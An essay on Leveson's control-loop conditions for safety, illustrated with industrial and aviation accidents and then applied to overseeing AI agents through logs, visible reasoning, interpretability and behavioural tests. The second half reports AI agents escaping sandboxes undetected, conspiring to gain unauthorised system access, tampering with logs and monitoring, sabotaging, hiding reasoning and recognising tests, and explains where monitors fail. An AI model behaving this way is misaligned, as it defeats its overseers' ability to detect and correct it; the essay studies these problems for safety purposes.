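| The design provides no feedback | 3.1 | 3 | Observability |
| Feedback goes astray | 3.2 | 3 | Observability |
| Feedback arrives late | 3.3 | 3 | Observability |
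| A sensor gives wrong information or none | 3.4 | 3 | Observability |
| Part of the process fails, lacks an input such as power, or meets a disturbance that nobody planned for | In the text, without a number | 4 | Usually action |

The last column is only partly Leveson's. She matches each condition to a part of STAMP, such as observability to the feedback channel, and sorts the flaws by the part of the control loop where they occur. Most of the column comes from combining the two, which she never does herself. The 2004 paper mentions a condition only once in its discussion of the classes of flaw, when it refers back to "condition 3" to introduce inconsistent process models.

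The two versions differ most over feedback. The 2004 paper gives it a group of its own, while the book discusses it under the process model, and the book's diagram uses the number 3 both for the model and on the feedback side. The book's grouping makes sense because feedback helps a controller only by updating its model. But it is more useful to keep feedback and the model separate, because a missing instrument and a misunderstanding of the process need different repairs.

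### Goal

Designers of implanted pacemakers assumed that patients would be adults who lay quietly in the doctor's office while somebody programmed the device. Doctors later began using pacemakers in children, and the original hazard analysis no longer held. Leveson classifies this example under the control algorithm because the controls weren't updated when the environment changed. It also fits under unidentified hazards, because if no analyst considered patients who won't lie still, the algorithm has no constraint to enforce for them, however well it is designed.

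Leveson illustrates wrong inputs from higher in the control structure with a friendly-fire accident. In April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The F-15 pilots had mistaken the helicopters for Iraqi ones. They had instructions to switch to an ordinary radio mode for a list of aircraft types that could not receive their anti-jamming broadcasts. The list omitted the Black Hawks, which lacked the new radio equipment, so the helicopters could not hear the fighters.

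This violates the goal condition only loosely. The instruction to use a mode the other aircraft could hear was correct. The mistake concerned a fact about helicopters, which belongs in the pilots' model. An input from a higher level violates the goal condition if it sets the wrong limit, and the model condition if it supplies a wrong fact.

The label can also depend on the level of the hierarchy. According to Leveson, a common flaw is that safety engineers work out a constraint but do not communicate it properly to the designers and testers. This is an action flaw at the safety engineers' level, because their command did not get through properly, and a missing goal at the designers' level.

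### Action

When the DC-10 lost its engine and its stall warnings, the pilots' commands also could no longer reach some of the control surfaces. The accident therefore involved both an observability flaw and an action flaw.

An action flaw can occur when every component works. *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) applies the classification to TCAS, a collision-warning system. TCAS issues instructions to climb or descend, and the pilot carries them out as its actuator. Even if the pilot is willing and the aircraft is working properly, the manoeuvre may be more than the aircraft can perform. Leveson's remedy is to give TCAS the performance limits of both aircraft. This improves its model without changing the actuator, so TCAS issues only instructions that the aircraft can follow.

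The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* involved flaws at two levels. An O-ring, a seal in one of the joints, failed to close a tiny gap that pressure created at ignition. Hot gas escaped, which led to an explosion that killed the crew. Leveson treats the O-ring as the control on this hazard, but it is passive and receives no commands, so the action condition fits it only roughly.

The conditions apply much better to the managers who decided to launch. Seals had eroded on earlier flights, and engineers had raised concerns about how the seals would behave in the cold. Some people had long known that the second O-ring did not provide a real backup, but nobody had entered this in the database at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, and the managers did not know it. The feedback they received was inadequate even though others in the organisation had the information.

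### Observability

In 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. The pilots wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart marked with an R. One of them typed R into the flight computer. But the computer used R for a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned towards the mountains.

The accident report cited the cockpit display as a contributing factor because it did not show waypoints behind the aircraft. This helped keep the crew from realising they had already passed the one they were looking for. Leveson classes this omission as missing feedback. She also uses the crash as an example of a flawed mental model, because the pilots did not understand how the computer labelled waypoints.

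Both descriptions are correct, and each suggests a different repair. A display that showed the waypoints behind the aircraft would have given the pilots better feedback. Training about duplicate labels, or a common standard for charts and computers, would have given them a better model. The book numbers both flaws as "flaw 3", so an investigator who recorded only that number could easily stop after finding one of them.

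### Model

The Mars Polar Lander is Leveson's standard example of a bad process model. Its software shut down the engines because its model wrongly showed the craft as already on the ground. The craft probably hit the ground at about 50 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*.

The software could have ignored the false signals from the legs if its model had specified that a signal while the legs unfold does not mean touchdown, so this is a flaw in the model, though it may look like a sensor flaw. Leveson and Thomas's handbook has a category for this, in which the controller receives correct feedback but misinterprets it.

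The control loop for developing the lander was also flawed. The journalist Warwick reported that testing did not reveal the signals because the touchdown sensors were wired incorrectly, and the engineers did not repeat the tests with the correct wiring. This violated the observability condition for the engineers, whose job was to find out how the software behaved.

This explanation of the Mars Polar Lander's loss is a reconstruction. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, found compelling evidence that the engines had shut down early. SpaceNews' *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* explains that this evidence came from extensive tests on Earth. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* adds that no flight data confirmed the early shutdown, so the review board could not rule out other causes, such as unsuitable ground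 at the landing site or a heat shield damaged by a micrometeoroid. If the heat shield failed, the loss would not be an example of this control flaw.

TCAS illustrates a model flaw that exists before any feedback arrives. The system gives no instructions below 500 feet, to avoid interfering with landings, and its designers assumed that pilots would switch it on while on the ground. If a pilot restarts it in the air and its altitude variable starts at a default of zero, it will give no instructions until it gets a reading from the altimeter, though the pilot may think it is fully working. Leveson recommends that every variable start as "unknown", so that the controller does not treat a default as a measurement.

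### A bad rule

A controller that meets all four conditions can still use a bad control algorithm. Suppose the invented reactor contains 15 units of catalyst and starts at its set point. The controller is set to keep the temperature within the 10-degree limit, has full cooling available, reads a perfect thermometer and has the exact equation. But its rule is to turn on the cooling above 9 degrees instead of above 7. The temperature rises to 3, 5.7 and 8.1 degrees. The cooling stays off, and the temperature reaches 10.3 at the next step, over the limit.

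The setting of 9 could also be seen as a false belief, which would make this a model flaw. Leveson and Thomas take this view of tuning in a footnote, where they say that the constants in a common type of industrial controller represent beliefs about how the process behaves, so badly chosen constants are a fault in the model. A setting of 9 would be right for a reactor with at most 9.5 units of catalyst, because 0.9 × 9 + 0.2 × 9.5 = 10. On this view, the setting represents a belief that there will never be more than 9.5 units.

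That works for a simple switch, which has no model beyond its setting. But this controller also contains the correct equation and the correct amount of catalyst. Its rule does not use them, so changing the model would have no effect.

The handbook does not consistently separate algorithm flaws from false beliefs about the process. It lists the assumption that an earlier command worked as a common algorithm flaw, but that assumption is also a false belief about the process. The indicator light at Three Mile Island encouraged the same assumption, and the natural repair there was better feedback.

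Control algorithms can also become inadequate over time. The Ariane 5 rocket flew a different trajectory from Ariane 4, but its inertial reference software had not been changed to match, and the rocket was lost shortly after launch. Leveson classifies this as asynchronous evolution, a type of control algorithm flaw. She also uses the loss as an example of a flawed process model, because another program interpreted an error message from the inertial system as flight data. Her classes therefore describe contributions to an accident, and one accident can involve several of them.

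This class of flaw is larger for people than for machines because people change their own algorithms. Leveson contrasts a car's cruise control, which might set the throttle in proportion to the gap between the actual and desired speeds, with a driver, who uses a different rule on ice or when late for an appointment. Operators also depart from written procedures to save time, often with good reason, since following every rule exactly can stop work.

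The reasons for such changes include workload, incentives and values. Leveson says treating these as inputs to the controller would oversimplify them, and in the book she considers it premature to classify them. Her list is therefore incomplete for human controllers, by her own account.

### Several controllers

The four conditions describe a single controller. Suppose two operators can each add catalyst to the hypothetical reactor, which already contains 10 units of catalyst. Both know the 15-unit limit and read 10 on an accurate gauge. Each adds 5 units, which would be safe if the other added none. The reactor now contains 20 units, and even full cooling cannot keep it below the temperature limit.

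Each operator's model left out the other operator, which could be classed as a model flaw. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to check what controllers believe about each other. But correcting the models may not solve the problem. If each operator knew that the other was about to add 5 units, both might hold back, and the batch would stay at 10. A rule that each may add at most half of the remaining allowance would keep the total at or below 15 without either operator needing to know the other's plans.

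Leplat found that accidents were most likely where two controllers act on the same process, or where their areas meet. In one study of the steel industry, 67 percent of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where groups worked together, although these were a small share of all work areas. At one iron and steel plant, a signal that showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace stopped working. Nobody repaired it because the furnace and transport departments were each waiting for the other to do it.

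In 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany, near Lake Constance, after receiving conflicting instructions from TCAS and the air traffic controller. One crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. Leveson points out that the aircraft would have avoided the collision if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller.

The ground controller had no direct information about what TCAS had told the pilots. TCAS's designers knew that this might cause problems but left the information out for technical reasons. Leveson calls the accident a coordination problem and describes the missing information as a gap in the controller's process model. Sending TCAS's instructions to the ground would close that gap. Alternatively, a rule that pilots must always obey TCAS would resolve the conflict without giving anybody more information, but it would create a new flaw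 to guard against, since a pilot might not follow the rule.

Older methods can miss such conflicts. The research organisation MITRE had drawn up a fault tree, a diagram of the events that could lead to an accident, for near collisions involving TCAS. It had almost 300 boxes and covered errors by TCAS, the pilot and the ground controller, but omitted the factors behind the Lake Constance collision. Leveson's analysis included them, though she admits that she wrote it after the accident and may have benefited from hindsight.

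### Delay

The 2004 paper lists time lags under execution, under feedback and, if the controller does not allow for them, under the process model. Leveson has also changed her view of what a controller needs to cope with delays. In the 2004 paper, delays in different parts of the loop require "different models". By December of that year they may require different "process models and controls", and in the 2011 book "different control algorithms".

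The underlying advice stayed the same. If the actuator or the process responds slowly, the controller has to predict when it will need to act. If feedback is slow, the controller has to predict when an earlier action has taken effect, or it may repeat the action unnecessarily.

The invented reactor shows why delay is hard to assign to one of the four conditions. The reactor again has 15 units of catalyst and starts at its set point, and its controller turns on the cooling above 7 degrees. Suppose the thermometer reports the temperature one step late. When the temperature reaches 8.1, the controller receives a reading of 5.7 and leaves the cooling off, and the temperature rises to 10.3. Now suppose the thermometer has no delay but each command takes effect one step late. The controller receives a reading of 8.1 and turns on the cooling, but the temperature still reaches 10.3 before the cooling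 starts.

Both delays produce the same temperatures, although the first is an observability flaw and the second is an action flaw. The 5-degree setting repairs both, because it allows for late readings as well as late commands.

If both delays occur together, a setting of 5 fails too. The cooling that could stop the rise from 8.1 to 10.3 would depend on a reading of 3 degrees, which is too low to trigger it. A setting of 2.5 degrees would allow for both delays. A designer who tested the thermometer and the actuator separately would find that the controller could cope with either delay alone. The limit applies to the total delay round the loop, so the designer cannot state it as a condition on a single part.

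### Are the four conditions sufficient?

The handbook lists more causes than either of Leveson's classifications. Leveson and Thomas illustrate these causes with a computer that should apply an aircraft's brakes after landing.

| Why the aircraft does not slow down enough | Class in the handbook | Condition it violates |
|---|---|---|
| The computer loses power | Controller failure | None of the four as Leveson words them |
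| The computer takes too long to process its data | Control algorithm | None, unless the conditions include a time limit |
| The anti-skid system briefly stops the wheels, and the computer concludes that the aircraft has stopped | Process model | Model |
| The wheels slide on a wet runway, so the touchdown signal does not arrive | Feedback | Observability |
| A wiring error keeps the command from reaching the brakes | Control path | Action |
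| The brakes work, but the wheels slide on the water | Controlled process | Action |

The goal condition is absent because the analysis starts from hazards already identified. The first row shows another gap, since a computer without power may have the right constraint in its memory, a sound model, working sensors and working brakes, but cannot use them.

The four conditions are therefore not sufficient for control. The controller must also be running and follow a suitable rule, its commands must fit with those of other controllers, and the whole loop must be fast enough.

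On a strict reading, the conditions guarantee only that at least one good rule exists. This holds if the constraint is right, the process starts in a state from which control is still possible, the actuators are strong and fast enough, and the model and readings are accurate enough to show which action is safe. With 15 units of catalyst and no delays, turning on the cooling above 7 degrees is such a rule. The controller that waited for 9 degrees met the same conditions but did not follow this rule.

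Adding a suitable rule as a fifth condition would close the gap for a single working controller. This is true almost by definition, because a suitable rule is one that keeps the process within its constraint. Checking that a rule does this is difficult in practice. Wahlström and Rollenhagen go beyond their own four conditions when they explain how to assess an existing control loop. They check that the model is valid, the incoming information is correct and the action part works, but also that the algorithm suits its purpose and the loop has enough resources. Finally, they ask how anybody would notice if the loop were working wrongly.

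Leveson and Thomas do claim that a different list, the four ways a command can be unsafe, is "provably complete". The controller may fail to give a command that is needed, give one that is unsafe, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for too short or too long a time. The claim is plausible because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can be wrong only in what it orders, when it comes or how long it lasts. But the list covers only the controller's output, so its completeness does not imply that any list of the causes of unsafe commands is complete.

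### The English reactor, classified twice

Leveson describes the accident at the English batch reactor as a case of a missing constraint, which is a goal flaw. The software needed a constraint that gave enough cooling water priority over the instruction to freeze the controls.

Her classification also allows the accident to be labelled a process-model flaw. The 2004 paper includes in this class cases where the programmers' model of what the software should do differs from the engineers'. It describes the most common fault as a model that does not define the right behaviour for every state of the process. Here, the instruction to freeze did not suit a plant that had just received catalyst.

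One way to choose between the labels is to repair one part, leave the other alone and see whether the accident still happens. Suppose the invented reactor has 12 units of catalyst and starts at its set point, and a false alarm comes when the cooling is at half power. The controller may have the exact equation, or a bad model which assumes that the temperature stays constant once the controls are frozen. Its instructions may be to freeze the controls after any alarm, or to freeze them only if the temperature will stay within the limit.

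| Instruction | Model: a frozen plant stays steady | Model: the exact equation |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze after any alarm | Crosses the limit at step 12 | Predicts this, freezes anyway and crosses at step 12 |
| Freeze only if the temperature will stay within the limit | Predicts no change, freezes and crosses at step 12 | Raises the cooling and settles at 4 degrees |

If the controller's goal and model are both faulty, fixing only one does not prevent the accident. A controller with the exact equation but the old instruction can predict the accident but is not allowed to prevent it. If it has the new instruction but keeps the bad model, it is allowed to act but does not, because at each step it predicts that the temperature will not change. The flaw is therefore in the goal if the model is sound, in the model if the goal already puts the limit first, and in both if neither is true.

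A third possible label is a wrong control algorithm. It would apply if the designers had given the programmers a clear temperature limit, which would have been the right goal, and the programmers had chosen freezing as a way to meet it.

The right label also depends on which controller it describes. The computer in England had an explicit instruction to freeze, so a better model would not have helped unless somebody also changed the instruction. The people who did the hazard study were controllers too, and their process was the design of the plant. They wanted a safe plant but had no adequate model of what the computer would do, so the constraint was missing from the software.

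Each label leads to a different repair. Treating the accident as a missing constraint leads to a new software requirement, or an interlock that holds back the catalyst until enough water is flowing. Either could prevent this accident quickly and cheaply, but would do little about other alarms at other stages of a batch. Treating it as a defective model leads to the kind of study Kletz wanted, covering every fault at every stage. Such a study takes longer and may reveal other missing constraints, but it protects the plant only once somebody has written those constraints into the design.

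## Can people observe the state of an advanced AI system?

The people who oversee an AI system are part of a control loop, as the operators of a reactor are, but it is less obvious what they should measure. Engineers can read a dangerous reactor temperature off a dial, whereas no dial shows whether an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, is about to do something its operators have forbidden.

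### AI oversight as a control loop

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) applies Leveson's theory to AI. In that theory, a system is safe while it stays within its safety constraints, so people have lost control of it once it violates them. This definition is broader than two others. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses "loss of control" for cases where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report reserves the term for systems that are outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Under the STAMP definition, an agent that deletes a database against its instructions is out of control, even if its operator turns it off a minute later.

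Barrett and colleagues point out that an AI system can be a controller or a controlled process. Their worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The agents would watch the chats, and somebody would have to watch the agents. When AI is the controlled process, the loop looks like this:

| Part of the loop | In the oversight of an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Controller | Automatic monitors, human reviewers, and managers who decide what to deploy |
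| Controlled process | The agent and whatever it can change |
| Control actions | Blocking a command, halting a run, withdrawing access, retraining the model |
| Disturbances | Users' requests, text planted by attackers, other agents |
| Feedback | Logs of actions, visible reasoning, internal activity, test results |

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies this control loop to a generic AI company whose agents write code for the company itself. Under the paper's definition, the company has lost control when its staff can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm.

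The analysis describes a company pieced together from public documents and assumes that it takes reasonable precautions. Some agents run in restricted environments, and people normally review code before it enters the company's codebase. Software flags, filters and summarises suspicious activity, and people examine a minority of cases in depth.

The analysis of the published rules found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Most of those in the monitoring layer concern quantities. One is a 30-minute monitoring delay, which may be too long given how fast agents act. If an agent made a change every ten seconds, it would make 180 changes before anyone received a warning about the first. Reviewers may also have too little time for the volume of code, and monitoring may exclude some kinds of code.

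Another gap is that reviewers check changes one at a time, so a hundred individually acceptable changes could together remove a protection without any reviewer noticing. Public documents describe controls such as lists of permitted commands, but not who writes the policy behind each list. They also don't name anyone with the authority to pause a deployment. Carlucci and colleagues stress that such people may exist inside companies without appearing in public records.

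### What the state consists of

In one sense, a company that runs an AI model on its own computers can observe the model's whole state. The model is a very large set of fixed numbers, called weights. The weights and the text so far determine the model's internal activity at each step, and the company can record all of that activity.

Safety constraints concern facts such as whether an agent is trying to sabotage code, and nobody has a reliable formula for deriving such facts from the numbers inside an AI system. Wahlström and Rollenhagen's point that observability depends on the analyst's choice of model is therefore especially important here. An AI system that is observable in a model with billions of variables may not be observable in a model with only the four or five variables that matter for safety.

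Those variables concern the system's actions, its reasoning and its dispositions. Actions are what it has done, and reasoning is how it is working on its current task. A disposition is what it would do in a situation that may not have arisen yet. Dispositions are the hardest to observe because they don't have to affect what the system is doing now. For example, a relief valve that would stick under high pressure looks the same as a sound one until the pressure rises.

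*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) gives four conditions for a person to oversee AI effectively, some of which concern the person's own state. The person needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable epistemic access to the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Causal power corresponds to Leveson's action condition. Epistemic access covers the observability condition and part of the model condition, because the person has to understand the information as well as receive it.

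Leveson assumes that a controller pursues its goal, and none of Leveson's conditions corresponds to Sterz's self-control or fitting intentions. A reviewer who approves code unread at the end of a long shift could meet all of Leveson's conditions and fail one of Sterz's, as could a manager who wants the product released this week. Barrett and colleagues note that some writers call the result passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight.

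### Scoring a monitor

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses "monitorability" to mean the extent to which monitors can catch an AI system misbehaving. According to its article *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), monitoring an advanced AI agent typically means having another one read its actions and reasoning. Monitorability is looser than the classical idea of observability. It comes in degrees and depends on the monitor as well as the system. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) extends the term to honest mistakes, which a system has no reason to hide.

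*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad runs it flags by the share of good runs it passes. A monitor that flags every run or no runs scores 0. One that flags 90% of the bad runs and passes 95% of the good ones scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

This score does not depend on how rare the bad runs are, but the reviewers' workload does. Suppose 100 of an agent's million runs are bad. The same monitor flags 90 of them and 49,995 good runs, so about one flagged run in 557 is bad. Reviewers who have time to check 1,000 of these alarms, picked at random, would find about two of the 90 bad runs. The operators at Three Mile Island had a similar problem with far fewer alarms.

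The tests behind such scores also have weaknesses. In one type, researchers make a small change to a prompt that changes the model's answer, then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the influence. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, a critique of Guan and colleagues' tests, objects that only one of their three types of test is about detecting harmful actions. A model's reasoning could include what influenced its answer to a quiz question and still leave out a theft the model commits.

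### Logs of actions

A log records the commands an agent ran, the files it changed and the messages it sent. If the agent cannot edit the log, the log is the hardest channel for it to distort. An overseer can use the log alone to check whether the agent contacted an outside computer. But the log does not record the purpose of an action, and many harmful actions look like ordinary work.

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) measured how much reading an AI agent's reasoning helps a monitor catch it misbehaving. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had agents try to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. When the agent was OpenAI's GPT-5, letting the monitor read the agent's reasoning raised the catch rate by more than 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR could see only summaries of that model's reasoning,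 which may explain the difference, but monitors also caught it very often from its actions alone.

When the monitor could not see the agent's reasoning, the outcome seemed to depend on their relative abilities. METR measures ability by time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. An agent with a long horizon relative to its monitor's was more likely to complete the side task undetected. A company that uses an older, cheaper model to monitor its newest one should therefore expect to miss more side tasks.

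AISI tested agents that were instructed to escape from a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng Technology, reports that 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in the weakest simulated sandbox succeeded without triggering an alarm. The figure for earlier models was below 15%.

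The 45% excludes the 64% of its runs in which the model refused to try. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, about 16% of all runs there were undetected escapes. AISI was also testing a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. So a log is good at exposing harm that takes many visible actions, but bad at exposing harm that takes only a few ordinary-looking commands.

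Logs become harder to use when agents work together. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes how OpenAI's internal agents conspired over several days to gain unauthorised access to computer systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models. METR published an investigation of the incident in August 2026.

Barrett and colleagues leave systems with several AI agents to future work, and this incident shows how much that omits. A plan shared among several agents is part of the state, but it may not be visible in any one agent's log. Similarly, neither of the two operators who each added 5 units of catalyst did anything unsafe alone. Overseers who expect each agent to work alone also have little reason to compare the logs. METR reconstructed a good deal afterwards, so the records contained useful information, but control required somebody to extract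 it while the agents were still working.

Other feedback has arrived much later. O'Keefe and Winter report that OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a software service, in May, and that independent researchers discovered the attack only months afterwards.

AISI also had an incident in which agents in a cybersecurity test took sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest tests. Before resuming them, it tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring runs in real time, and reassessed the design of the tests, as *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. Real-time monitoring shortens the feedback delay, while tighter internet access restricts the agents whether or not anybody is watching.

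### Visible reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. When a hard problem takes more steps than a model can do internally, the model has to write some of them down, where a monitor can read them. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from rival AI companies, called this a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety.

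The early evidence was encouraging. Guan and colleagues found that monitors do better when they can read a model's reasoning than when they see only its actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, which suggested that they would also be bad at disguising it.

Visible reasoning can become less informative if a model needs less written reasoning or can choose what it writes. AISI found movement toward both at the same time.

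AISI measures how much a model can do without writing by giving it mathematics problems, each rated by how long a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes with no written working. According to ifeng Technology, the best result for any model tested earlier was about six minutes. A monitor that reads only the model's text would not see planning of that difficulty if the model did it without writing.

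AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. These models were following an explicit instruction, and AISI has no figures on how often they do anything similar in ordinary use. In OpenAI's tests, which come a little closer to answering that question, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

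The developers agree that their models' reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors. OpenAI's report on Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes a drop in how much "incriminating information" the model's reasoning contains when it misbehaves. But when OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work, they were open about it in their reasoning. METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself.

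Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for the causes. One is perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. At a perplexity of 8, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity and some changes in architecture were associated with a greater ability to reason without writing. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and training on text from other models could both increase a model's control over what it writes.

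The finding about reinforcement learning is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's March report that control over reasoning fell quickly with more training after the initial stage. The difference may depend on what the later training rewards. Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they still expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

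The link with perplexity is the more worrying result. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles evidence that models with lower perplexity are consistently better at unwritten reasoning. Lower perplexity means better text prediction, which is the goal of the first and largest stage of training. If the connection holds, developers cannot restore chain-of-thought monitorability by reversing one bad decision, because the general improvement they are seeking weakens it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who co-wrote both the 2025 position paper and the November study, has warned against a race into unmonitorability, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

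### Internal activity

If a model does more of its reasoning internally, overseers can try to measure it there. Interpretability researchers study how the numbers inside a model produce its behaviour. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to explain fully how this happens. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

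An overseer may need only a few facts about what a model is representing, rather than a full account, just as the cooling switch in the invented reactor needs only one temperature. Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and that Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools. They are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

The Jacobian lens is one tool of this kind. A Jacobian is a table that lists how much each output number would change if an internal number changed slightly. Averaging this table over many pieces of text gives a fixed rule for turning the activity at one layer of the model into the words that this activity favours. If somebody asked a model to add three and four and square the result, the lens might show "seven" partway through the computation, even if the model wrote only "49".

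Some positions in the text contribute mostly noise to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve the lens by sorting the activity into clusters, fitting a separate table to each, and combining the tables with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. The new lens picks out intermediate steps more reliably, though Ayonrinde and Lindsey caution that the result is preliminary.

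Checking such an instrument is harder than building it. An engineer can test a thermometer in boiling water, whose temperature is known. Researchers can check a lens on arithmetic, where they know the correct intermediate step, but they have no comparable standard for an intention to deceive. They can train a model to have a hidden aim and see whether the lens detects it, but a lens that passes might still miss an aim that arose by itself.

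Companies also differ in their progress. *Astra is hard to monitor* states that OpenAI was investing in several such techniques but using none when it released Astra, and concludes that there was "no promising backup plan". That may be true of OpenAI, but Anthropic's monitors show that a partial backup exists.

### Behaviour in tests

Overseers mostly learn about a model's dispositions by putting it in a tempting situation and recording what it does. Such tests have found differences between models. AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued acts of sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to have this problem.

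Even a perfect test record gives little information about rare failures. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each task would still pass 3,000 independent tests about 5% of the time. At the same rate, it would fail about 1,000 times over a million real tasks. AISI acknowledges that it tests only a limited number of scenarios.

Observing a model's state is even harder if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose one model misbehaves in 2% of real situations but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. A second model recognises no tests and misbehaves 0.2% of the time everywhere. Both will misbehave in 0.2% of tests, but the first will misbehave ten times as often in use. More tests of the same kind would not help to tell them apart. In the classical theory, a system is unobservable if two different states always give the same readings.

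In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. Overseers can therefore no longer assume that models never consider whether they are being tested. The 96% figure does not measure how misleading the tests are, however, because a model may decide that it is not being evaluated, or decide that it is and behave no differently.

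People noticed both examples because the models wrote the thought down. If models come to recognise tests without mentioning it, overseers will need another way to tell the two imaginary models apart. Reliably detecting the thought "this is a test" in a model's internal activity would be enough.

### A process that responds to measurement

The rank test for observability assumes a fixed relationship between state and reading. The reactor's thermometer follows the same rule every day, and installing it does not change how the reactor heats up. The theory also allows for an instrument that disturbs the process in a known way, because the controller can correct for the disturbance as it does for its own cooling commands. The theory has no correction for unknown effects, and AI oversight can have two of them.

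A model may behave differently when it detects a monitor, as OpenAI's agents did by writing less. The overseer then learns how the model behaves under observation, but also wants to know how it behaves at other times. Keeping the monitoring secret might help for a while. Monitoring everything might also help, because no behaviour would go unobserved, but only if the model has no chance to act unmonitored.

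Training a model on the measurement used to observe it does more lasting damage. Suppose a model takes 20 forbidden shortcuts in 100 tasks and mentions 15 of them in its reasoning. If developers penalise every mention, training can reduce the penalty by making the model take fewer shortcuts or mention fewer of them. When the number of mentions falls to five, the developers cannot tell whether five shortcuts remain or 20, because they have trained both the model's behaviour and the reasoning they use to observe it.

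Developers may be able to train in the opposite direction. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor's verdict. Their measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output:

I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning).

If half of a model's programs contain a back door and its reasoning always shows which ones, the mutual information between the reasoning and the presence of a back door is 1 bit. It is 0 if the reasoning is the same either way. The method improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had been degraded by other training, including one that had learned to hide things from a monitor. It also helped with models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

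This result is promising, but the formula does not require the model's text to be understandable to people. A model that wrote "blue" before every program with a back door and "green" before every other program would also score 1 bit, and a human reader would learn nothing until somebody worked out what the words meant. The reward also concerns what the model is about to produce, and does not directly encourage candour about why it is producing it or what it would do next week.

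### Which constraints overseers can check

The argument that people can meet the observability condition is strongest for narrow constraints, and some of the most useful constraints on AI agents cover only actions.

| Constraint | What the overseer must observe | Can overseers observe it now? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent must not contact outside computers | Network traffic | Yes, if all traffic passes through a point they control |
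| No unreviewed code may join the company's own | Each proposed change and its approval | Yes, though reviewers may misjudge what the code does |
| The agent must not follow a long plan against its instructions | Reasoning and actions over many steps | Often, but less reliably as models improve |
| The model must not behave worse when nobody is watching | A disposition | Not from its behaviour in recognisable tests |

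The situation in the third row is better than the trends might suggest. Jordan Taylor, who led AISI's work on the subject, said in 2026, as a personal assessment, that current oversight is "pretty decent" because AI systems that deliberately do bad things can usually be caught. AISI also considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, which may well be true of large harms.

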